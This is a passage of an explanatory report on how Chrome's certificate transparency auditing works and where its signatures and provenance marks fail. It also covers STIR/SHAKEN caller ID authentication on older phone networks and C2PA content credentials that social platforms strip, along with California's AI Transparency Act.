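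The browser could ask the log to prove that it contains the certificate, but each request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Google chose to check a sample instead. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, dates the first checks to Chrome 90. They covered only users who had turned on Enhanced Safe Browsing, an optional security setting. For these users, Chrome uploads a small sample of certificates and timestamps to Google, which looks for them in the logs.

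Google later extended auditing to users with the default Safe Browsing setting, using a more private method. Chrome turns a certificate's log entry into a hash, a short string that acts as its fingerprint, and sends Google only the first part. Google returns the endings of all known hashes that begin the same way. If the list should include the matching ending but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate, timestamps and site name. Users who turn Safe Browsing off get no auditing, as DeBlasio confirmed in 2023 in the thread *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022).

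Chrome engineers told Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, that the browser samples about one connection in 10,000, and that a user on the default setting can never send more than three full reports. If each victim's browser has one chance in 10,000 of checking a hidden certificate, an attack on 100 people has about a 1% chance of detection, rising to about 99% for an attack on 50,000. An attacker can lower these odds by blocking the reports.

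Auditing has caught failures, such as the log Sabre 2025h1 missing its deadline for publishing entries. But DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that auditing was not effective against a targeted attack. A higher sampling rate would reduce privacy. Lehmkuhl calculated that, because most visits go to popular sites, the partial hash often narrows the possibilities to about two sites, and DeBlasio accepted that the original privacy analysis had overlooked this. A targeted attack remains possible but difficult, because the attacker still needs a trusted authority and two log operators. In April 2022, Google considered auditing good enough to stop requiring a timestamp from a Google log, as Ristić (2022) explains in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*.

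A planned redesign would remove the promise. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority signs the fingerprint of a whole tree of certificates, and the website sends the browser a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. An authority could not issue a certificate without including it in a public tree. Google wants the change mainly because quantum-resistant signatures would make ordinary certificates much larger. It plans to start issuing the new type publicly in early 2027 with existing log operators, and to set up a programme for other authorities later that year.

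### Software that does not check

Chrome stops enforcing CT if its list of recognised logs is more than 70 days old. Logs normally accept only certificates that expire within a certain six-month period, so new logs keep replacing old ones. A browser that enforced CT with an old list would not recognise the new logs and would block legitimate sites. According to Ayer, Firefox and Edge also fail open on computers that have gone without updates.

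Android had no built-in support for CT before version 16, so some developers used an open-source library that downloaded Chrome's log list each time an app started. If the list was not in the expected format, the app crashed. DeBlasio (2025) reports in *When log list users go bad* that such crashes affected tens of millions of users, including customers of McDonald's, UPS and a number of banks.

Google has since stopped adding new logs to the list it serves to these libraries. To keep old apps working, it planned to add two imitation logs and published their private keys. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists* acknowledges that anyone can use the keys to make any certificate pass the libraries' CT check without logging it. An app that still relies on a list containing these imitation logs runs the check but gets no protection from it.

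Other software does not check for timestamps. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's domain name lookup service. Fina said they were internal tests. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) notes that most programs that use such services do not require CT, so an unlogged certificate would also have worked on any device that trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because Fina happened to log the certificates.

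Even so, the entries were in public logs for up to 18 months before anyone alerted Cloudflare, a company that runs CT logs and sells other site owners warnings about unexpected certificates. Its own system did not flag certificates that named IP addresses, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because they were too noisy. Even a complete log can fail to protect site owners if they do not monitor it. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

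### Dependence on a few log operators

Anyone can run a log, but browsers recognise only those that meet strict conditions. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, lists 99% availability among Chrome's requirements. Feisty Duck reports that many logs now hold more than two billion certificates, and that the number will at least double as certificate lifetimes shrink to 47 days by 2029.

Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, counted how often each log's timestamps appeared in new certificates. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, was the only one that spread its certificates evenly among the available logs. Others mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. DigiCert and Sectigo are also authorities, and both used a mix of their own logs and Google's. An authority that runs a recognised log can sign one of the required timestamps itself, so it would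 need only one outside operator's help to hide a short-lived certificate.

Concentration also makes failures more disruptive. Stark and colleagues calculated in 2018 that if Chrome had disqualified two logs, Google's Pilot and a Symantec log, 12% of the compliant sites in the Alexa top 10,000 would have needed new certificates or timestamps. Chrome, Firefox and Edge also share a weak point because they all get their lists of logs from Google, while Apple keeps its own.

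A newer design, Static CT, may bring in more operators. Feisty Duck puts the cost of running the first such log at about $10,000 a year. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes a small operator that launched a production log in July 2025. Let's Encrypt was using that operator's timestamps by spring 2026. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt would shut down its older-style logs in February 2026 and keep only static ones.

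### The rule of June 2026

For years, Chrome's rules did not forbid certificate authorities from issuing unlogged certificates, although these certificates failed in browsers that enforced CT. Some customers wanted them to keep the names of internal systems private.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) ended this option for the authorities that Chrome trusts. Since 15 June 2026, they have had to submit every precertificate to at least one log that Chrome recognises before issuing the matching certificate. An authority that fails to do so must publish an incident report, and Google can restrict or remove it. Google recommends logging the final certificate too, but does not require it. DigiCert, which stopped letting customers opt out of logging on 1 June, incorrectly describes both steps as mandatory.

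The change should help people whose software does not check timestamps, since certificates from these authorities will appear in the logs whatever program uses them. It would not have applied to Fina, which Chrome did not trust. It also would not stop someone who steals an authority's signing key and issues certificates without logging them, because only software that refuses unlogged certificates can block those.

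The rule also sets no formal penalty for some careless errors. In December 2025 Ayer found that 16 authorities had issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected, mostly because the authorities had used logs that not every browser recognised yet. A week after the first public warning, only five had fixed their systems. Those certificates would generally satisfy the new rule, because the authorities had logged them.

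### How much depended on Google's market power

CT's history supports the objection that it succeeded because one company controlled a very popular browser. Certificate authorities adopted it as Chrome's deadlines approached, and Stark and colleagues doubt that it would have spread widely without Google and Cloudflare. Copying the method for AI would require a gatekeeper in a similar position.

But market power alone was not enough. Chrome also supported key pinning, which failed, although Google never made it compulsory. CT required much less of website owners, and Google introduced it in stages that limited the damage from each mistake. Google had reason to be cautious, since users who saw too many errors could switch browsers.

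A separate worry is that Google has too much control over the result. It writes Chrome's rules, decides which logs Chrome recognises, runs logs of its own, audits timestamps and issues certificates. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* complains that supporters are promoting the static design through Chrome's market position instead of through a standards body. MerkleMap has a stake in the matter because it monitors the logs, and the static design forces monitors to make major changes to their software. The standards process had produced a successor to the original CT specification, but almost nobody adopted it, partly because it was incompatible with existing systems. But Google cannot settle everything alone. In April 2026 Rob Stradling of Sectigo noted in Valsorda's thread that Apple still required at least one timestamp from an older-style log.

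Public logs also make it harder for Google to act arbitrarily against an authority. In the Symantec case, Google gave its findings to other organisations that maintain lists of trusted authorities, and they could check the evidence themselves. Timestamp auditing offers less assurance because it takes place on Google's servers and, as Stark and Thompson acknowledge, users have to trust Google to identify logs that misbehave.

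## Caller ID authentication: signatures lost on older phone networks

A caller can make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen. Some businesses do this legitimately, to show their main number on calls from every desk, but fraudsters do it to pose as banks. In December 2019 the US Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required phone companies to authenticate caller ID with digital signatures, using a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, has continued to add rules since. Carriers were therefore under pressure from the law, rather than from a browser like Chrome, as certificate authorities had been. The largest carriers now sign most of the calls they exchange with one another. But at the end of 2025, by one measure, fewer than half of all calls had a signature on arrival, probably mainly because of old equipment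 along the route.

### One call from a bank

Suppose a bank phones a customer in a small town. The bank's carrier starts the call by sending a setup message over its internet-based network. As the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains, the carrier adds its name, the bank's number, a digital signature and the location of the public key that verifies the signature. Other carriers pass the message to the customer's carrier, which checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

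The carrier also chooses one of three attestation levels to show how much it knows about the caller. Level A means the carrier put the call onto the internet-based network, can identify its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. Level B means it knows the customer but has not verified that link. Level C usually means it has no relationship with the caller, as when it brings in a call from abroad.

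An honest bank's calls may not qualify for an A-level attestation. If the bank gets its numbers from one company and places its calls through another, the second company cannot directly confirm that the numbers belong to the bank. If the bank buys its service from a reseller, the signing carrier may know only the reseller.

### Where the signature disappears

STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks. Some carriers still use older technology, mostly time-division multiplexing (TDM), whose setup messages cannot hold the signature. If the bank's call crosses one such link, the signature is lost, even if the bank's carrier signed the call correctly and every later carrier uses modern equipment. The customer's carrier is ready to check the signature but never receives it. The effect is the same as when a social platform drops a picture's metadata, except that the old link could not have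 kept the signature.

*Caller ID authentication by intermediate providers*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires carriers in the middle of a route to pass signatures on unaltered. They may remove a signature if they reasonably believe the signature threatens their network's security, or if they must remove it for technical reasons to complete the call.

According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), when an honest caller's call loses its signature, carriers further along the route may wrongly block it or label it as spam, which in many cases wastes what the first carrier spent on signing.

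### What the coverage figures count

Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call-screening and network services to carriers, found that 85% of the traffic the largest US carriers exchanged with one another in 2025 had signatures, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers. The figures appear in GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), a summary by the mobile industry's trade association. Neither figure covers calls between a large carrier and a small one, which may include the bank's call.

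In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, 44.4% of calls still had a signature when they reached the receiving carrier. The data come from well over a hundred carriers that use TransNexus software, so they are not a random sample of American calls. The figure also includes signatures that a carrier added partway along the route, which may reveal little about the caller. Only 33.4% of calls arrived with a level A or B signature.

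TransNexus attributes the low figure to older links, but the figure also reflects calls that nobody signed, and it does not separate the two causes. In its 2025 document, the FCC cited an earlier TransNexus figure of 42.8% and wrote that as many as 57.2% of calls that may have been signed at the start lose their signatures on the way. The FCC's number is 100% minus 42.8%, so it includes any calls that were never signed and is an upper limit on the losses in transit.

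### Why fraudulent calls gather in the gap

A signature identifies the carrier that signed a call, which helps investigators trace illegal calls to their source more quickly. A carrier that profits from fraud therefore has a clear incentive to hide its identity. It can obey the law by signing the call and then send it over an older link, which erases the signature. TransNexus suspects that some carriers do this deliberately, and TNS believes that bad actors hide their robocalls (automated calls) among the smaller carriers, which have been slower to modernise. Both companies infer these motives from traffic data, and both sell products that address the problem.

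A small number of carriers may be responsible for most illegal calls. The FCC cites an analysis by the company ZipDX in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of illegal calls and 45 for about 90%. Nearly 11,000 companies were in the FCC's register of voice providers at the time. Most small carriers with old equipment are therefore probably not sources of fraud, though their networks can help hide it. Other carriers have little reason to refuse illegal calls, since they earn money by carrying calls. Consumer advocates told the FCC of one case in which carriers kept accepting scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco after repeated traces had identified it as the source.

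### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows only who vouched for the number. A scammer who legitimately rents a number and gives the carrier proper identification can qualify for level A, just as a spammer can authenticate their own domain.

Carriers also give level A to calls that do not qualify for it. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave it to 3,978 calls that showed a false number and played an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found level A or B on more than half. TNS found that in the first half of 2025, certain top carriers gave level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while the other carriers gave it to 57% of theirs.

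Some fraudulent calls get level A attestation even when carriers handle paperwork carefully. GSMA describes how scammers use SIM boxes to start calls from inside a mobile carrier's trusted network, so the carrier vouches for those calls as it would for any subscriber's.

As a result, level A is poor evidence that a call is honest. The FCC quotes an estimate by Numeracle, a caller-identity company, that 48% of illegal calls have level A. In TransNexus' December data, 30.1% of all calls had it. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but they give a recipient no reason to trust a call because it has level A. TransNexus also found level A on 88.1% of calls from the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls.

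The Governance Authority, which runs the signing system, can withdraw a carrier's permission to sign. It has done so after FCC enforcement cases and when carriers did not pay their fees. Carriers that drew complaints about false attestations have generally corrected the problem and kept or regained their permission. The FCC knows of no case in which the Governance Authority suspended or removed a company that issues signing certificates, whereas browser makers have been much stricter with certificate authorities.

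### A growing duty with one large exemption

The TRACED Act set a deadline of 30 June 2021 for carriers to use STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks. The FCC gave carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer one or two more years, depending on whether they had their own facilities.

It then extended the duty to carriers in the middle of the route. From 30 June 2023, gateway carriers, the first US companies to receive a call from abroad, had to sign any unsigned call that displayed a US number. From the end of that year, domestic intermediaries had to sign unsigned calls they received directly from the originating carrier. These rules increase the number of signed calls, but a carrier that has never dealt with the caller can honestly offer only level C.

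Many carriers hire another company to sign their calls. New rules for these arrangements took effect on 18 September 2025, according to tlp.law's *FCC Publishes 3rd Party Caller ID Authentication Rules in Fed. Reg* (2025). The carrier must choose the attestation level itself, have the contractor sign with the carrier's own certificate, and put the arrangement in writing. Investigators can then trace the signature to the carrier responsible for the call rather than to its contractor.

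Almost none of this applied to older networks. Congress told carriers to take "reasonable measures" to authenticate calls there too, but it also told the FCC to delay the requirement until a suitable method was reasonably available. Under the FCC's 2020 rule, a carrier can either upgrade its whole network or keep proof that it is helping to develop or test a solution. Belonging to an industry working group is enough, even through a representative. A carrier can therefore comply while its equipment discards every signature it receives, much as a domain owner can adopt DMARC with a policy of "none", which doesn't require receivers to block emails that fail the check.

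In April 2025 the FCC proposed to end the exemption. It argued that suitable methods now existed and that carriers should have two years from the date of the new rules to adopt one or finish upgrading. Carriers had generally met earlier signing deadlines of 10 to 15 months.

### Sending the signature by a separate route

The most promising workaround leaves the old link unchanged. The bank's carrier sends the call over the older network and, at the same time, publishes the signed information to an internet server called a call placement service. The receiving carrier retrieves the information from there and can check it as if it had travelled with the call. Several of these services share information with one another, so the two carriers don't have to use the same one.

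This method can bridge an old network in the middle of a route. USTelecom, a trade group, told the FCC that without further steps the method would not work when the caller's or the recipient's own carrier has old switches. TransNexus disputed this, replying that the standard includes examples of that case.

There are two alternatives to the original separate-route method. The first puts some of the signed information into the older network's own messages. Each pair of directly connected carriers needs an agreement to trust what the other sends, and some of the information may not fit. The second, published in December 2024, uses call placement services, as the original does, but neighbouring carriers must agree on which one to use. Every carrier with an older link on the route has to adopt this method, so one that doesn't can still stop the signature from getting through. The FCC proposed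 to approve the original method and the first alternative, and asked for more evidence on the second.

The version that works better when some carriers don't participate raises privacy concerns. ATIS, the industry body that published all three standards, warns that the open network of services could expose each carrier's calling patterns to every service, and that attackers might reuse captured information. It suggests that the 2024 version may be preferable for these reasons. NTCA, which represents rural carriers, answered that the original standard had already addressed the privacy problem. Retrieving the information can also delay call setup, and a signed call may sometimes appear unsigned.

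Some carriers already send signatures by a separate route. Wabash Communications told the FCC in 2021 that it had done so for over a year and that the method worked very well. TransNexus later counted about 50 users. Critics said that the products on sale were proprietary and did not follow the published standard.

### Who should pay

Cost estimates vary widely. TelcoBridges, a supplier, said the gateway device that some carriers would need costs $1,000 to $40,000, and TransNexus said prices start at about $7,000. But USTelecom reported that at least one of its members might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, because it would need new equipment or connections at almost every old switch. Suppliers have a reason to give low estimates, and carriers have a reason to give high ones. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because one device may be enough for a small company, while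 a large company has many switches.

The carrier GCI said that putting signatures into the old network's messages would not work in remote Alaska, because many local exchanges there lack the necessary signalling system. Aureon considered sending signatures by a separate route cheaper for small and rural carriers.

The cable industry's association, NCTA, objected to any compulsory workaround because carriers that had just paid for one would have less reason to upgrade. Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs* reports that rural carriers support upgrading to internet-based systems but object to paying a disproportionate share while larger carriers gain. This is the mismatch of costs and benefits that Thaler describes, although rural carriers would gain something too, because fewer of their customers' calls would arrive looking suspicious.

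The FCC says the law makes this expense unavoidable for any carrier that keeps an old network, so only the timing is open. It considers the risk of acting now, that a better method will appear after carriers have paid for the current ones, to be small. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it leaves open how the cost should be divided.

### What became of the proposals

The exemption remained in force more than a year after the 2025 proposal. eCFR's *Caller ID authentication in non-IP networks* shows that on 14 August 2026 carriers could still choose between upgrading and helping to develop a solution. When the FCC proposed a long list of changes to STIR/SHAKEN in May 2026, it did not address the exemption, which it considered irrelevant to those changes.

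The May proposals mostly concern carriers' conduct. They would write the attestation levels into FCC rules, make carriers investigate the companies that send them calls, and have the Governance Authority pursue false attestations more actively. One proposal would partly address the gap by requiring all intermediaries to sign unsigned calls that reach them from older networks. More calls would arrive signed, but the new signatures would not restore what the bank's carrier had vouched for.

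The FCC has made more progress on removing the old networks themselves. The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) is a final rule that makes it easier and cheaper for carriers to replace them. In October 2025 the FCC also proposed that established local carriers' special duties to connect with competitors end by 31 December 2028. In 2026 it proposed to phase out intercarrier payment rules that may encourage carriers to keep TDM equipment.

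### Refusing carriers instead of calls

A large carrier could in theory refuse every unsigned call. At December 2025 levels, the carriers in TransNexus' data would then have turned away more than half of their incoming calls, including many from honest people in rural areas. US rules therefore restrict which companies can pass calls to a carrier. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) explains that a carrier may accept calls directly from another provider only if that provider is listed in a public FCC database. Unsigned calls from listed providers mostly still go through.

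The FCC used this power in November 2026, when it gave carriers two days to stop accepting traffic from eight companies that had ignored requests to help trace illegal calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). That month it also voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining US numbers directly (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026), but neither decision concerned missing signatures.

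A listing is easy to get, though. The database has more than 11,000 entries, and the FCC worries that dishonest providers can get in, or return after removal. In July 2026 it proposed stricter entry requirements, audits and new ways to keep removed companies out. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* describes suggestions that attorneys general have offered the agency.

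## Content credentials on AI images and video

All eight social platforms that The Washington Post tested in October 2025 removed content credentials. Several belong to companies that help run the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the standard. Image and video files have room for the credentials and the platforms run modern software, whereas old telephone links lose a caller's signature because their messages have no room for it. Participation was voluntary for years, but California's rules for AI generators took effect in August 2026, and its rules for large platforms start on 1 January 2027.

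### What a manifest contains

Content credentials are stored in a part of the file called a manifest. According to C2PA's technical standard, *Content Credentials*, a manifest contains statements called assertions, which cover details such as how the file was created, how it was edited and what device captured it. In examples from World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, an assertion might describe a photograph as "Digital capture sampled from real life" and an AI video as "Pure algorithmic media".

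The generator's software hashes the picture's data and stores the result in an assertion, which ties the manifest to the picture. C2PA calls this a hard binding. The software then writes a claim. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* lists the claim's main fields, including the name of the software, the location of the signature, and the location and hash of each assertion. The software then signs the claim with a private key, and a certificate shows whose key it is.

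A checker first confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted authority and that the signature matches the claim. It then recalculates the hashes of the assertions and the picture. If a forger changes an assertion from "AI-generated" to "photograph", its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger also updates the hash in the claim, the signature no longer matches. Moving a genuine manifest to a different picture breaks the hard binding.

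A valid manifest therefore shows which tool signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture is truthful. The checker also doesn't look for traces of AI in the picture itself, as IPTC (2026) explains in its answers to common questions about C2PA. IPTC, the International Press Telecommunications Council, sets technical standards for news media and promotes content credentials.

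Harmless changes break the binding too, because any change to the image data changes its hash. Shrinking a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 replaces all its data, and saving it again at lower quality alters the data even if nobody can see a difference. If the software writes only the new picture, the manifest is lost. If it copies the old manifest into the new file, the hashes no longer match, and a checker will report that someone modified the picture after signing. To keep the credentials valid, the software has to sign a new manifest for the new copy and include the old one as part of the picture's history.

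IPTC describes the metadata as "removable by design". Many tools have legitimate reasons to remove metadata, and forcing it to persist might cause compatibility problems and take control away from users.

### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose a news site illustrates an article on flood planning with an AI picture of a flooded city, and a reader saves the picture and posts it on LinkedIn.

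The generator has to write and sign the manifest, but some products skip this step. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that in October 2025, OpenAI offered software developers a version of its Sora video generator that added neither content credentials nor a visible watermark.

The news site's publishing system then makes several copies of the picture for different screen sizes, and each copy needs its own signature. A content delivery network (CDN) may compress the picture again. IPTC says that most CDNs can keep the metadata if the publisher chooses the right settings. IPTC estimates that a certificate identifying the publisher costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, but expects most of the total cost to come from fitting the signing system into the newsroom's work.

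When the reader posts the picture, LinkedIn has to read the manifest before resizing the file, show the result, and sign the copy that other users will see. LinkedIn does the first two. It puts a small "cr" pin on the picture, which users can click to see which tool made the picture and who owns the signing certificate. But IPTC found that the copy LinkedIn displays has no manifest. If a second reader saves that copy and posts it elsewhere, the next platform receives an unmarked file.

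On most other websites, viewers see no pin at all unless they have installed a browser extension.

A platform can label a picture correctly and still remove the metadata that everyone after it in the chain relies on. It can therefore do well on tests that count labels and fail tests that check whether the metadata survives.

### Tests on live platforms

Washington Post reporters generated one video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained content credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials. Only YouTube showed a notice, which described the clip as "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

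Because platforms process video automatically, one clip is reasonable evidence that a platform's ordinary processing removes the manifest, but much weaker evidence of how often platforms label AI content. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use content credentials to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

Indicator counted labels on a larger scale in two audits. In the first, it published 516 posts over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

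For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than in the first audit. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram the smallest share.

Both audits tested an easy case. The generators came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and the platforms had promised to label it. The labelling rate for deceptive content is probably lower.

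IPTC's crawler checked ordinary websites instead of social platforms. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that by 1 July 2026 the crawler had analysed 6,845 images and found manifests in 15 of them (0.22%). Six had OpenAI's signature, and four came from IPTC's own website. The other sites on its list are mostly news outlets, such as The Kathmandu Post and The Astana Times. Thirteen of the manifests were valid, and one had an expired certificate. The remaining one had a valid signature, but the image data had changed, which IPTC says typically happens when a CDN recompresses the file.

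Most of the 6,845 images probably never had a manifest, so the 0.22% figure doesn't measure how many manifests survive. It does show that unsigned pictures are normal on news sites. IPTC hopes people will eventually treat missing credentials as a warning, but judging by its own figures, that is a long way off.

### Platforms that read one format and miss another

IPTC compared the results of Indicator's second audit with the metadata in the files and found that many of the failures followed a pattern. OpenAI and Google both put C2PA manifests in their files but used different versions of the standard. Meta AI used an older and simpler method, a "digital source type" tag in the file's ordinary photo metadata. Meta AI's files seemed to lack content credentials, as Indicator reported, but some contained a machine-readable mark.

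| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Metadata it appeared to read | Files it tended to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA | Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | The tag, and simpler C2PA manifests | Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | C2PA | Meta |
| TikTok | About 33% | C2PA | Meta, among others |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The tag | OpenAI, Google |

LinkedIn labelled everything from OpenAI and Google but did not support Meta's format, while Pinterest labelled files from OpenAI and Meta but did not support Google's. If each of the three companies supplied about a third of the test files, the one unsupported format explains almost the whole shortfall on each platform.

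Instagram's choice of format explains only part of its poor result. Instagram did not seem to read C2PA manifests, so it could not have recognised OpenAI's or Google's files. But again assuming that each company's generator produced a third of the 105 images, about 35 came from Meta AI, and Instagram labelled at most 15 of those, even though Meta owns both the generator and the platform.

IPTC recommends that every generator include both the tag and a C2PA manifest. This looks like an easy fix, because each of the five platforms already reads one or the other. Three generator companies could close much of the gap without waiting for the platforms to change their software. But the tag has no signature, so anyone can add it to a real photograph or delete it from a fake one.

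Indicator found that the outcome depended on the device it used to upload a file, not only on the file's format. For example, a phone app that compresses a video for upload could remove the manifest before the platform can read it. TikTok's score is also hard to reconcile with what IPTC wrote in July, that the platform automatically labels uploads whose C2PA metadata identifies them as AI-made. TikTok may have improved after March, or its system may miss some manifests.

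### Committee members and their replies

In July 2026, IPTC listed Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members of the C2PA steering committee, along with Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Instagram and Facebook, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so all three companies helped run the coalition while their platforms removed its metadata. OpenAI was a member while one version of Sora left the metadata out. Twitter was an ordinary member of the coalition until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X.

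The companies said little about the results. Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon told The Washington Post that content credentials were one part of Google's approach and that adoption would take time. Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond to the newspaper, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok gave Indicator background information after its first audit. They did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

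Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and lack only the will. The evidence supports him on reading manifests. LinkedIn recognised both OpenAI's and Google's versions in March, so other companies of similar size could too. Signing a new manifest for every resized copy of every upload is more work, and none of the tests shows how hard it would be. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, asked companies that face real technical obstacles to describe them so others can help.

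Some platforms have announced changes since the second audit. TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Hutchinson reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026) that X began testing a system in November that detects and tags posts that may be AI-made. On 2 December, Hutchinson wrote in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (2026) that Facebook was changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content.

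Facebook's rule comes closest in this field to a gatekeeper's penalty, because creators who omit the label would lose part of their audience. But to enforce the rule, Facebook has to recognise that an unlabelled post is AI-made, and it can't tell that from missing credentials alone.

### The privacy case for removing metadata

Some people remove metadata for good reasons. A photograph's metadata can include the photographer's name and the time and place of capture, which could endanger someone who films soldiers or police. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, notes that C2PA, in its own study of possible harms, accepts that governments might misuse the system and that its use "may result in human rights violations".

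C2PA lets a later editor redact some assertions. The new claim lists what the editor removed, so a checker can tell redaction from tampering. But the World Privacy Forum notes that some types of assertion cannot be redacted and that redacted information may sometimes still be accessible. IPTC says many tools do not yet support redaction well.

For now, IPTC advises news publishers to strip all C2PA metadata from a picture before publication and attach a new manifest with only the details they are willing to vouch for. This practice, which IPTC calls "clean slate stamping", lets a publisher protect a source while telling readers that it vouches for the picture. But readers can no longer check the original camera's signature and have to trust the publisher instead. Paul Reinitz, a consultant whom IPTC quotes, argues that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible, and that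 a trusted go-between is the practical compromise.

The privacy argument is much weaker for AI images, because a manifest can show that a picture came from a certain company's generator without identifying the person who typed the prompt. A platform could protect its users by removing names and locations while keeping the information about AI. Deleting everything is easier, because the details share one signed manifest and the platform would need to redact it properly or sign a new one.

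### What California requires, and from when

California's AI Transparency Act began as *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), which covered companies that make AI generators. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other parties in the chain. On 30 September 2026, after the Act took effect, the governor signed two more amendments, SB 1000 and AB 2713.

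| Start | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Makers of AI generators | Mark AI content and offer a free tool for checking it |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, show it and avoid removing it |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the required marks |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Mark captured content by default and give users a choice |

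SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) sets the current rules for generators. The Act originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold with immediate effect, so the rules now cover almost any generator available to the public in California. The company must, as far as technically feasible, put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that its system creates or alters. The disclosure must include the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The tag that Meta AI used in March would not be enough by itself, since it describes only the type of source.

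The company's free checking tool must accept an uploaded file or a web address, and other software must be able to use it. The company can also send users to a suitable tool run by someone else. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 dropped an earlier duty to offer users a visible label. Viewers therefore depend even more on platforms to show them the hidden disclosure.

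SB 1000 also deals with customers who license a generator and disable its marks. A company that knows of such a customer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The customer then has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system, and to report back. If the customer does neither, the company must tell the state's attorney general. But the company has no duty to look for such customers, so some may go unnoticed.

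The platform rules apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services that had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous twelve months. A messaging service counts only if a user can send content to more than 100 people at once. From 1 January, these platforms must detect whether content has provenance data and show users clearly whether that data identifies the content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera. They must also display the details, link to them or offer them as a download. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the current text of the rules.

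A platform must not knowingly strip this provenance data or a digital signature, as far as that is technically feasible. AB 2713 extended the ban to files that users download from the platform. The California Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, also describes this change. It would therefore be hard for LinkedIn to defend showing a pin on a picture that no longer has its manifest, unless it can show that keeping the manifest is not feasible. The law addresses only part of the privacy objection. The ban on stripping provenance data covers only data that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user, and the duties to detect and show provenance data do not require platforms to keep or display personal information. But the ban also covers digital signatures, which by the Act's definition identify the user or entity that vouches for the signed information, so a signature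 in a photographer's own name may have to stay.

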